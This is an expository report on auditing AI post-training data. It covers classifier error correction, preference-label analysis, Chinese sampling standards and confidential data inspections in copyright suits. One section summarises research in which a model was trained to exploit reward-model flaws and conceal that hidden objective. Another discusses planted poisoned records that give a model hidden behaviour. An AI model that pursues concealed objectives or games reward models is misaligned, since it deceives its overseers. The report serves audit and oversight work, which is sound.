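A program can easily count the records that carry a particular licence tag, although the tag itself may be wrong. Other counts require judgement, such as how many prompts reveal a medical condition, how many answers contain illegal content or how many records teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. A million records are too many for people to read, so the auditor uses a classifier, a program that flags records that probably have a given property.

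Two numbers describe the classifier's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other records that it correctly leaves alone. The flags are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

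The Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical tests, corrects the share of records a classifier flags for the classifier's known error rates. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of a dataset as health information. The true share is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.1%. In a dataset of a million records, about 11,240 would contain health information. The classifier correctly flags 10,110 of them, misses 1,120 and wrongly flags 9,890 others, so almost half of its 20,000 flags are false alarms. A developer that reported the raw 2% would fail a 1.5% limit that it had met.

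When the property is rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. At a specificity of 99.5%, the same 2% flag rate would mean a true share of 1.7%, and at 98.5% it would mean 0.6%. At 98% the result is zero, and below that it is negative. The auditor therefore has to know the specificity to a fraction of a percentage point, which takes a lot of checking by hand. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an HIV survey in East Africa. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arose because the specificity was estimated from a trial with only 32 people who did not have HIV.

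The same arithmetic applies to a dataset. If the auditor estimated the 99% specificity from 1,000 harmless records that people had checked, the 95% confidence interval around the 1.1% estimate would run from about 0.4% to 1.8%. With 10,000 checked records, it would run from 0.9% to 1.3%. Scanning more of the dataset would barely narrow the interval.

The classifier is now often a language model working from written instructions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to such models, using error rates measured on examples that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can fail. In its tests, language models marked other models' exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, the denominator of the formula was 0.53 when Gemma 4 31B marked one model's answers and 0.18 when it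 marked another's, and a small denominator magnifies every error. In one biology comparison, using the error rates measured on one model's answers to correct the other model's score ranked the two in the wrong order, with apparently high confidence. Contractors, users and several language models may all have written parts of a post-training dataset, so an auditor would need to measure the classifier's error rates separately for each source.

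Classifier errors can make a count of political content in post-training data unreliable. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified the open data behind OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their classifier marked 2.27% of the sampled instruction records as left-leaning and 0.36% as right-leaning. In the preference data, the figures were 1.88% and 0.42%. None of these figures are corrected for classifier errors. On 2,923 American news articles, the classifier had found 59% of the left-leaning ones, and 83% of its left-leaning labels were correct, which implies that it wrongly marked about 8% of the other articles as left-leaning. If it made mistakes at the same rate on the instruction data, the corrected share of left-leaning records would be minus 11%, which is impossible.

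An impossible answer like this means that error rates measured on news articles don't apply to instruction data. The classifier did better on web documents from the pre-training data, but that test included no neutral documents, and the classifier marked 97% of the instruction data as neutral. The lean to the left is probably real, because on the news articles the classifier produced only about three left-leaning false alarms for every two right-leaning ones, far short of the six-to-one ratio in the instruction data. The exact ratio is much less certain than the published interval of 5.75 to 6.90 suggests, since that interval covers only sampling error.

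### Showing that something is absent

Suppose the developer of the million-record dataset deletes all 20,000 flagged records and asks for a second scan. The classifier now flags nothing, even though the dataset still contains the 1,120 records with health information that it missed the first time.

In this case the clean result should make the auditor suspicious. A classifier with 99% specificity should wrongly flag about 9,800 of 980,000 harmless records. If it flags none, somebody has probably already filtered the data with the same tool or a very similar one. Filtering is legitimate, but the auditor then learns little from the scan about the records that remain. The auditor would do better to use a classifier that the developer has never seen.

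It is easier to show that data contains no forbidden items when the rule defines those items exactly. A program can compare every record with a list of telephone numbers or web addresses and determine whether any of them occurs in that form, though it will miss a number written out in words. No search can prove that a broad category like "health information" is completely absent, and a random sample can only put an upper limit on how common it is. A regulator that wants a rule it can check would have to ban a specific list of items or set a maximum share for the category, rather than require that the data contain none.

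### What the labels reward

The label on the ibuprofen pair, "B is better", could reflect a preference for caution, for accuracy or simply for longer answers. Only a large number of pairs can show which of these the labels favor. An auditor who already suspects a pattern, such as a preference for flattery, can find the pairs in which one answer is more flattering and count how often that answer won. Counting flattering answers without checking whether they won would not be enough, because the model learns to avoid what rejected answers contain. For the same reason, the share of left-leaning text in OLMo 3's preference data does not show whether its labels favor left-leaning answers.

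Finding patterns that nobody thought to look for is harder. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed an automated method with three steps:

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses long lists of numbers through a few active features, then learns 32 recurring differences between answers. On average, four are active in any one pair.
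2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that phrase to 300 other pairs. If its verdicts don't match the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature.
3. A regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

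The first two steps show which preferences a dataset could measure, without using its labels. If the answers being compared never differ in how secular or religious their values are, for example, the labels can't show which of those values people prefer. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, workers received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted for four answers with "diverse values", and they differed more in substance. An auditor could run this check before the developer pays for any labels.

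The researchers found contradictory preferences across seven datasets. In Anthropic's early comparisons, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, refusals were 31 points less likely to win, and in the examples, users preferred unsafe answers to refusals of toxic requests. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs made a reward model trained on the data much better at recognising safe answers. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism were 12 points more likely to win. A rule against rewarding flattery might reasonably cover this last pattern, though optimistic advice isn't always flattery.

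The method finds correlations and cannot show why a worker chose an answer, so its descriptions need careful reading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, which could be misread as a dislike of sustainability. Yet 75% of these workers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The method also does not suit questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The researchers removed these because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

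The features also leave a good deal unexplained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average at predicting the labels, while a reward model that people can't interpret scored 0.766. The readable features therefore recovered about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. In a further check, 60% of workers' written reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

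*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) had earlier prompted a language model to compress preference data into readable principles. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as this method, which also missed the unsafe voting in LMArena. A later method, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), splits a reward model into specialised parts and describes each one in words. It reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the autoencoder method. Its descriptions mostly identify topics, such as requests for advice on a personal or professional problem. An auditor could learn from them where a part of the reward model applies, but not what it rewards there.

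*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to list reasons for choosing each option, then condensed the reasons into named dimensions. For films, wines and moral dilemmas, 10 or 15 dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation between options. For chatbot answers, 15 dimensions captured only 6%. That is a share of all the differences between answers, including many that no judge cares about, so it doesn't contradict the two-thirds figure above. It does suggest that a short list of named qualities leaves out much of what a pair of answers contains.

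The later result most useful for an audit may be a test of whether patterns found in the data appear in the trained model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that separated chosen from rejected answers in Dolci, the open collection used to post-train OLMo 3. They then trained a Llama model on the preference pairs with DPO and compared its answers before and after. Their predictions across the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how much each concept changed (R² = 0.9), while those tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%.

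Some of the findings would worry a regulator. Dolci contained pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on safety after training than before. It also became more likely to go along with the user's ideas on speculative physics questions. Many of the prompt groups behind such findings made up only about 0.1% of the data, so a summary of the dataset's 30 strongest patterns could easily omit them.

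A developer could give an auditor the list of features and their effects without disclosing any records. Someone would still have to run the analysis on the full text. Movva and colleagues used OpenAI's models to produce the embeddings and descriptions. For confidential data, the auditor would need models that run on the developer's premises, and would have to choose the settings itself so that the developer could not pick ones that hide an unfavorable pattern.

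### When annotators disagree

A rule might also require annotators, the people who label the data, to agree with one another. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when one label is common. If two annotators each call 95% of answers safe and agree on 95% of them, they would have agreed on 90.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

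Kappa here is 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In a study by Ceron and colleagues, two annotators judged the political stances of 200 documents. Their average kappa was about 0.65, ranging from 0.48 on financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection. Such disagreement makes a classifier's error rates uncertain too, because the "true" labels used to measure them come from human annotators.

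*Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that low agreement can come from ambiguous text or differing values, so it doesn't necessarily mean careless work. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs did much worse overall than bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators preferred the paragraphs. A minimum agreement score would encourage developers to discard pairs of answers that annotators disagree on, and the remaining data would overstate how much the annotators agreed.

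Annotators also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human judgements and found that the inconsistencies were biased in particular directions, so they did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. When an auditor finds a prompt labelled harmless, that label may therefore result from a decision about whose judgements to keep.

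Annotators' consistency can be measured only if the dataset records more than the winning answer. Ghafouri and colleagues call for repeating questions in separate sessions, asking the same question in different wordings, randomising the order of answers and recording data on who gave each judgement. Even with these measures, a consistency check would not detect that one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", because each would judge consistently.

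### Facts outside the dataset

An instruction record doesn't show whether its writer agreed to its use, and an entry in a "reviewed" column doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the record. To check whether workers consented, were trained, or had their work reviewed by someone else, an auditor needs contracts, training materials, payment records and logs of who did what and when. Documents held by a data vendor or a payment company are more convincing than the developer's own, because the developer would find them harder to change. Logs can also show that a claim of separate review is false, for instance if the same account both labelled and reviewed a pair. The auditor would need to ask the workers whether they understood what they had consented to.

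Developers could make labels much easier to check by storing the steps that led to each one. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, have a language model record a fixed set of attributes for each prompt and answer, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the answer refuses. Eight written rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, from "helpful compliance" down to "harmful compliance", and the answer with the better verdict is labeled as preferred. An auditor with the stored attributes and the rules can recompute every label without running the model again.

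The recomputation proves that the developer followed its rules, but not that the model got the attributes right or that the rules are any good. The ibuprofen pair shows how the rules can fall short. If the model classifies the topic as harmless and both answers as informative, both receive "helpful compliance", and the tied pair gets no label and drops out of the training data. The system records whether an answer contains a warning, but none of the eight rules uses that fact. In a test on 200 prompts, the model failed to give usable attributes for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm, where a missing label may matter most.

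Orr complains that an inventory leaves out the developer's reasons, which he thinks determine whose interests the data serves. His complaint applies to every measurement of contents. He thinks documentation written afterwards doesn't supply them, because it turns a series of improvised decisions into a tidy account and hides the points at which someone could have objected. One of his examples is that outsiders don't know how the large developers' web crawlers decide which pages to collect first.

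His objection matters less when a rule concerns only the data's contents. If the law forbids a developer to train on a patient's medical notes, an auditor only has to check whether the notes are in the dataset, whatever the developer's reasons. An auditor can also check a limit on the share of synthetic records, if their origin is marked. His objection matters most for rules about motive, such as the US purchasing order's ban on intentionally building in partisan judgements. A lopsided set of labels could result from a deliberate choice, a careless vendor or an unrepresentative group of workers. To tell these apart, an auditor would need the drafts of the labelling guidelines and the messages in which staff argued over them, if the developer has kept any.

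## What can an assessor prove by checking a random sample, as Chinese standards require?

Reading a random sample is the easiest way to check a claim about a large dataset. Three Chinese national standards, in force since 1 November 2025, set how many records to check and how many may fail. They cover instruction and preference data as well as web text. A sample of 4,000 records can show fairly reliably that less than 5% of a dataset breaks the rules. It reveals almost nothing about whether the dataset contains a few hundred bad records, and it proves little if the developer can influence which records the assessor reads.

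### Three standards and 31 risks

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued three standards for generative AI in 2025. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (GB/T 45654) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, and its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (GB/T 45652) covers pre-training and fine-tuning data, and *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (GB/T 45674) covers data labelling.

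The annotation standard defines preference annotation much as the rest of the field does, as annotators scoring or ranking two or more answers to the same prompt. It also divides all labelled data into functional records, used to train a model to do tasks, and safety records, used to train it to answer safely.

A "clean" record is one without any of the risks listed in the service standard. There are 31, in five groups:

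- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and their physical or mental health
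- two failings in sensitive services such as medical information, namely seriously inaccurate answers and answers that don't help the user

The first group includes political censorship. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft annotation standard by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the standard's definition of safety extends to censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unfavourably. Two assessors will usually agree on whether a record contains pornography, but they may disagree on whether it harms the national image or fits one of the catch-all categories that end each of the first four groups. The same dataset could therefore score 97% with one assessor and 94% with another.

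All three documents are recommended standards, which is what the "T" in GB/T stands for. Within them, the word 应 ("shall") marks a requirement and 宜 ("should") marks a recommendation. Most of the figures for post-training data fall outside the "shall" clauses:

| Rule | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a source if over 5% of its sampled content is illegal or unhealthy | GB/T 45654 | Shall |
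| Check at least 4,000 records by hand, with at least 96% clean | GB/T 45652 | Pass mark in the assessment method |
| Check at least 10% of records by software, with at least 98% clean | GB/T 45652 | Pass mark in the assessment method |
| Cover the listed risks in the safety records | GB/T 45674 | Shall |
| Have at least 200 safety records for each risk | GB/T 45674 | Should |
| Make safety records at least 3% of all labelled data | GB/T 45674 | Should |
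| Have a reviewer approve every safety record | GB/T 45674 | Shall |
| Discard a batch if failures exceed 5% of its safety records | GB/T 45674 | Shall |

The service standard also contains the 4,000-record and 10% tests, but in an appendix that is only for reference. The data standard puts them in its main text and applies them to both pre-training and fine-tuning data. This matters for post-training because a sample of 4,000 records from a pool of 10 billion web pages and a million fine-tuning records would probably contain no fine-tuning records.

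The size of a dataset determines which of the two recommendations about safety records is more demanding. If each record covers one risk, 200 records for each of 31 risks makes 6,200, which is 3% of about 207,000. The 200-per-risk figure is therefore more demanding for datasets smaller than that, and the 3% share is more demanding for larger ones. An assessor is supposed to look up the safety share, but the annotation standard's list of expected results gives no figure for it, so a developer with a share of 1% would miss the recommendation without failing the assessment.

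### Who does the checking

Under the data standard, either the developer or a third party may carry out the assessment. Companies that buy labelled data can also use the annotation standard to inspect a delivery. For a manual check of labels, the organiser must pick annotators who did not work on that batch. This gives the check some independence, though the checkers may still have the same employer as the original annotators.

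The standards matter mainly because of filing. Providers file a service with the internet regulator if it can shape public opinion or mobilise the public. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the service standard's forerunner from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), instructed providers to assess themselves when filing and to submit the report. The service standard does not repeat that instruction, but its introduction lists filing among the work it supports. It can therefore have real force for a company that wants to launch a chatbot, even though it is only a recommended standard.

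Filing is now routine. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had filed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), up from 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had registered with local offices. Providers must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A user can tell from that number that the service went through the procedure, but not how many of the 4,000 records failed or who counted them.

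In the introduction to its translation of the final service standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### The problem of rejected answers

A test for clean records is poorly suited to preference data, because a good safety record often contains forbidden content. In one example from the annotation standard, a user asks how to download pirated software. The chosen answer refuses and cites copyright law. The rejected answer recommends piracy as a way to save money and introduces a list of download addresses. The developer includes the rejected answer so that training makes the model less likely to write similar answers.

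The annotation standard allows for this by requiring only the chosen answer in a safety record to be free of all the risks. In a functional record, both answers must be free of them, though the rejected one may be bad in other ways, as in an example where someone planning a trip to Beijing is advised to visit Nanjing instead. Whether the ibuprofen pair meets the standard can therefore depend on how it is classified. An assessor could reasonably decide that "Yes, that's fine" endangers the user's health, which would be acceptable in the rejected answer of a safety record but would breach the standard in a functional record.

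The 96% test makes no such distinction, since the data standard counts records without risky content and does not mention rejected answers. Suppose safety pairs make up 3% of a preference dataset, the minimum that the annotation standard recommends. Suppose also that every safety pair has a forbidden rejected answer and all the other records are clean. Under a literal reading of the data standard, the dataset is 97% clean, so it would pass the manual test but fail the 98% software test if the software recognised the forbidden answers. If the developer raised the safety share to 5%, the dataset would almost certainly fail the manual test too, so the developer would be penalised for doing more safety training.

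An even stricter check in the data standard requires a sample of 1,000 records or 10% of the filtered fine-tuning data to contain no known risky content. If 3% of the records contain forbidden text, the chance of drawing 1,000 without any is less than one in a trillion. Assessors presumably exempt rejected answers, although the standards don't include this exemption, because otherwise a developer that followed the annotation standard's own examples would almost certainly fail.

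An exemption makes sense only if the assessor also checks the labels. If someone swaps the labels on the piracy pair, the record trains the model to help with piracy, but a program that scans only the text gives the same result as before. The assessor therefore has to judge the prompt, both answers and the label together, and count the record as bad if forbidden content appears in the chosen answer.

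### How much 4,000 records can show

A sample of 4,000 passes if it contains at most 160 bad records. Suppose the assessor draws the sample at random from a much larger dataset and recognises every bad record. If a share p of the dataset is bad, the number of bad records in the sample follows a binomial distribution, with

mean = 4,000 × p

standard deviation = √(4,000 × p × (1 − p))

At p = 5%, the sample contains 200 bad records on average, with a standard deviation of 13.8. To pass, it would have to contain at least 40 fewer than average, a gap of almost three standard deviations, which happens about once in 600 draws.

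| Bad records in the dataset | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

The test therefore distinguishes a dataset with 3% bad records from one with 5% very well. A dataset exactly at the 4% limit passes about half the time, and changing the sample size would not change that much, because the count is as likely to fall below the limit as above it. If the sample passes, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 4.6% of the dataset is bad. A dataset of a million records could still contain up to about 46,000 bad ones. The size of the dataset hardly affects these odds, so a sample of 4,000 works as well for a billion records as for a million.

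Software can check a far larger sample. A 10% sample of a million records contains 100,000, which reduces sampling error to less than a tenth of a percentage point. Classifier error then matters much more, especially because the standards name keywords and classifiers as tools for both filtering the data and testing what remains.

A dataset can also pass overall when one component of it is bad. If preference pairs make up 5% of a developer's fine-tuning records, about 200 of the 4,000 sampled records will be preference pairs. If half of those are bad and all the instruction records are clean, the sample contains about 100 bad records and passes comfortably. To make a claim about the preference data, an assessor has to draw a separate sample of 4,000 from it.

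Several of the "shall" clauses require sampling without giving a sample size, which weakens them. A developer has to sample each source and reject it if over 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. If the developer samples 100 items, a source with 8% bad content will pass 18% of the time. For functional labels, the developer must spot-check every batch by hand and discard the whole batch if it finds illegal or unhealthy content. If 1% of the records in a batch are bad, a developer that checks 50 records will find at least one bad record 39% of the time, while one that checks 300 will do so 95% of the time. Developers have an incentive to check few records, because checking more means throwing away more data.

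This problem doesn't arise with safety records, because a reviewer has to approve every one. The 5% limit for discarding a batch applies to a complete count, so there is no sampling error. An assessor still can't be sure that the reviewers paid attention.

### When no failures are allowed

Some of the service standard's checks allow no failures. In one, the assessor draws 4,000 records from all the training data and looks for personal information. The dataset fails if even one record contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis.

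The strength of a clean result follows from the chance of getting one. If a share p of the dataset is bad, the chance that n random records are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 4,000 sampled records are clean, the bound is 3 / 4,000, or 0.075%, so the assessor can be 95% confident that no more than about 750 records in a million contain unlawful personal information. For 1,000 clean records, the bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. To show that at most one record in a million is bad, the assessor would need about three million clean records.

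Random sampling is least effective at finding a small number of planted records. Suppose there are 250 among 10 million, which may be enough to give a model a hidden behaviour. A sample of 4,000 contains 0.1 of them on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Even if it does, the assessor has to recognise the record as planted, and the dataset would still pass the 96% test with one bad record. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the assessor would have to read about 120,000 records. At a minute each, that takes 2,000 hours, compared with 67 hours for 4,000.

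The software check would draw a million of the 10 million records, including about 25 of the planted ones. However, it looks for known kinds of forbidden content, so its keywords and classifiers would find nothing to flag if the planted records are harmless-looking answers to prompts that contain an odd phrase. The data standard recommends screening separately for poisoned data, and the service standard requires regular tests of the model for backdoors.

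### Why the draw has to come after the commitment

These figures assume that the developer could not predict or influence the sample. The standards require random selection but don't specify who selects the records or how, and they don't require the developer to freeze the dataset before sampling. The data standard requires developers to keep training batches separate and give each an identifier to make the data traceable, but an identifier, unlike a hash, stays the same when somebody edits a record.

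If the assessor announces the 4,000 positions before the developer has committed to the data, the developer can put clean records in those positions. The dataset is then certain to pass, even if the other 996,000 records are all bad.

A developer that draws its own sample can pass the check without altering its data. If 4.5% of its records are bad, each sample has a 7% chance of passing. If the developer draws ten samples, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. It can then report only that sample, and readers of the report can't tell that it drew nine others.

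A better procedure uses the Merkle tree, which fixes the records and their order behind one published code:

1. The developer publishes the root of the tree and the number of records, ideally before training begins.
2. A random number then comes from a source that the developer does not control, such as a public lottery drawn after the root appeared.
3. A hash function turns this number into 4,000 positions. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
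4. The developer hands over the records at those positions with the codes that link them to the root, and the assessor checks every link. For a million records, the codes come to about 2.6 megabytes.

The random number used to choose the sample has to be new. If the positions were calculated from the root alone, the developer could not predict the hash, but it could try many roots until one gave a sample that passed. Changing the random number attached to one record changes the root, and therefore the sample. In a tree of a million records, each attempt takes only about 20 new hashes plus the calculation of the positions. A developer that knows which of its records are bad could get a dataset with 5% bad records through after about 600 attempts, which is a trivial amount of work for a computer.

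The assessor should also count a record as bad if the developer says that the record is lost or cannot legally be shown. Otherwise the developer would have an incentive to lose bad records.

Even a perfectly random sample does not prove which records the developer trained on. A developer could add a million harmless filler records to a million real ones, which would cut the share of bad records from 5% to 2.5%. The sample would then pass almost every time, and the developer could leave the filler out of training.

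### What the assessor still gets to see

Sampling keeps most of the text private. If the dataset has a million records, the assessor reads 4,000 of them, so any particular person's record has a 0.4% chance of being read. But the assessor reads them in full, and if 1.1% of the dataset's records contain health information, the sample will include about 44 such records. Each repeated audit exposes more records because it needs a new sample.

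The developer can run the software check on the larger sample on its own premises and report only the number of flags, but the assessor then has to trust that the developer ran the right program on the right records.

The Chinese assessment method also goes well beyond the records themselves. Under the service standard, an assessor examines:

- the rules that annotators follow
- their training and examination records
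- at least ten sets of task logs, to confirm that different people labelled and reviewed the data
- at least 10% of the purchase records for commercial data, with contracts and the sellers' assurances
- users' permissions for at least 1,000 of their inputs, or 10% of them, if the developer trained on these

These documents contain much of what developers most want to hide, including who supplies their data and what they tell annotators to prefer.

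The sample also reveals some of this, and a competitor could learn a good deal from it. Anyone who reads 4,000 random records can estimate the share with any given feature to within about 1.6 percentage points, without seeing the other 996,000. The estimate is as precise for features the developer considers trade secrets as for forbidden content. An assessor looking for pornography can also work out what proportion of the prompts concern programming, how often the preferred answer is the longer one, and how readily the developer wants its model to refuse.

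## What do auditors learn from confidential access to data and training documents?

Anyone who reads a few thousand random records can work out much of a developer's training recipe, so developers want to control who reads them. In a confidential inspection, a few named people see the material under rules about what they may take away. They can find out whether particular text is in the data, and often what the developer was trying to teach the model. Everyone else receives the inspectors' conclusions, and the developer often has a say in how much of the evidence is shared with them.

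### The secured room in the OpenAI case

The best-documented example comes from the copyright suits that The New York Times, the Daily News and other newspapers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2024, a judge approved rules that the parties had agreed for searching OpenAI's training data. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order* (2024), an inspection works like this:

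1. The newspapers give five days' notice. They name each reviewer in advance, and each one signs a non-disclosure agreement, shows photo identification and signs a log on entering and leaving.
2. OpenAI provides a laptop in a secure room, connected to the computer that holds the data and to no unauthorised machine. A file sent beforehand lists the contents and explains how to search them.
3. Reviewers bring in no phones, cameras or drives. They can ask OpenAI to install extra software, normally a week ahead. OpenAI may watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
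4. Reviewers type notes on a separate computer. The notes may record file names, numbers of hits and match scores, but no training data, and they may not be encoded or encrypted.
5. To use a passage in court, reviewers save it in a "Print Request" folder with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI has seven business days to hand it over or object, and a judge settles any dispute that remains.

The rule on notes would suit an auditor of post-training data. A reviewer could leave with the finding that 1.1% of the records contain health information, or that the longer answer was preferred in 62% of the comparisons. The second figure would also be valuable to a rival, which is why the notes stay confidential. The ban on encoded notes stops reviewers from smuggling out text, but it could also keep an auditor from recording the dataset's hash, since 64 apparently random characters look like encoded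 text. An audit agreement should therefore explicitly allow auditors to record the hash.

The newspapers could establish that an article was in the files, where it was and how closely it matched, and could obtain printed passages as evidence. OpenAI had to produce the data as it kept them "in the ordinary course of business", and a party that doctors evidence risks court sanctions, so the claim that the data are authentic is stronger than it would be in a voluntary audit. The rules define training data as whatever OpenAI used to train the relevant models, a definition broad enough to include instruction and preference data. However, OpenAI itself assembles the files, so a search that finds nothing cannot rule out that a dataset is missing from them.

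Searching for known text is also much easier than judging preference data. A newspaper searches for copies of its own articles, but an auditor who wants to know whether the labels reward flattery has no reference text to match and needs the annotation guidelines as well as the records. The inspection rules cover only the data, so the newspapers would have to request guidelines separately.

OpenAI supplied two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for the inspection. According to eDiscovery Today (2024), the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November when they told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally deleted potentially relevant data. The engineers had erased the contents of one machine on 14 November. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the recovered data was incomplete and that the newspapers had to redo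 weeks of work at significant cost. OpenAI's lawyers blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested, and said there was no reason to think any files were lost.

Whoever was at fault, the inspectors' results were stored on a machine that OpenAI controlled. A neutral party could have kept a copy. If the inspectors had also saved every search as a script, they could have repeated the searches automatically. They could have confirmed that the data was still the same if OpenAI had published the root of a Merkle tree over the files.

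Other courts have adopted similar arrangements. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the judge in the authors' case against OpenAI in California adopted rules for a secure room with a computer isolated from the internet. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order requiring another developer to produce a training dataset, for which the parties had to file an updated security plan under seal. Lawyers still argue over which datasets are relevant and in what format developers must supply them.

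Authors suing Anthropic agreed to nearly identical terms with the company in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025). The stipulation also specifies the software on the computer, which is the programming language Python and four packages for handling tables, arithmetic, simple machine learning and text. These are enough to count phrases or train a basic classifier, but not to run the method that Movva and colleagues used to find unexpected preferences, which relies on large language models. The plaintiffs' experts could ask Anthropic to install such a model, but it would have to run without the internet, on whatever hardware Anthropic provided.

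### What training data adds to an audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested how well auditors can discover what a model has learned to pursue. The researchers deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if users would not want it. They did this in stages:

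- They trained the model on synthetic documents describing supposed flaws in reward models. One of these flaws was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.
- They rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws and held others back.
- They trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

The finished model also exploited flaws that were described only in its training documents. A person chatting with it might notice that it included chocolate in an odd place without learning how this habit was connected to the others.

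Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders to look for meaningful features inside the model.

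The result is weak evidence that auditors need the data. If one of the four teams was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the ordinary interface. The other three teams had the weights as well as the data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the weights. In a follow-up study, the researchers extracted the model's knowledge of reward models by having it write the user's side of a conversation, which requires no access to the training data.

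The planted data was also unusually easy to interpret. It included documents that described the flaws, so a team that found them had most of the answer. Ordinary preference data contains no such descriptions. If thousands of labels favour agreeable answers, an auditor can read many individual pairs and find each choice reasonable. The experiment supports giving auditors the data, but they would probably take longer to find a problem in real preference labels.

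By late 2026, outside evaluators had similar access at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, were working in the company's offices on company equipment. Their job is to assess risk, and nobody planted an answer for them to find, so their work can't be scored against a known solution.

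### What documents can show on their own

An auditor can learn a good deal before opening a dataset, from the documents that a developer writes to direct the work.

| Document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation guidelines | Which answers the developer told annotators to prefer | Whether the annotators followed them |
| Grading rubrics | What earns points on a particular prompt | How the grading model applies the criteria |
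| Training recipe and logs | Which datasets the developer planned to use, in what order and for how many passes | Whether each dataset matches its description |
| Published behaviour specification | How the developer wants the model to behave | Which records, if any, teach that behaviour |

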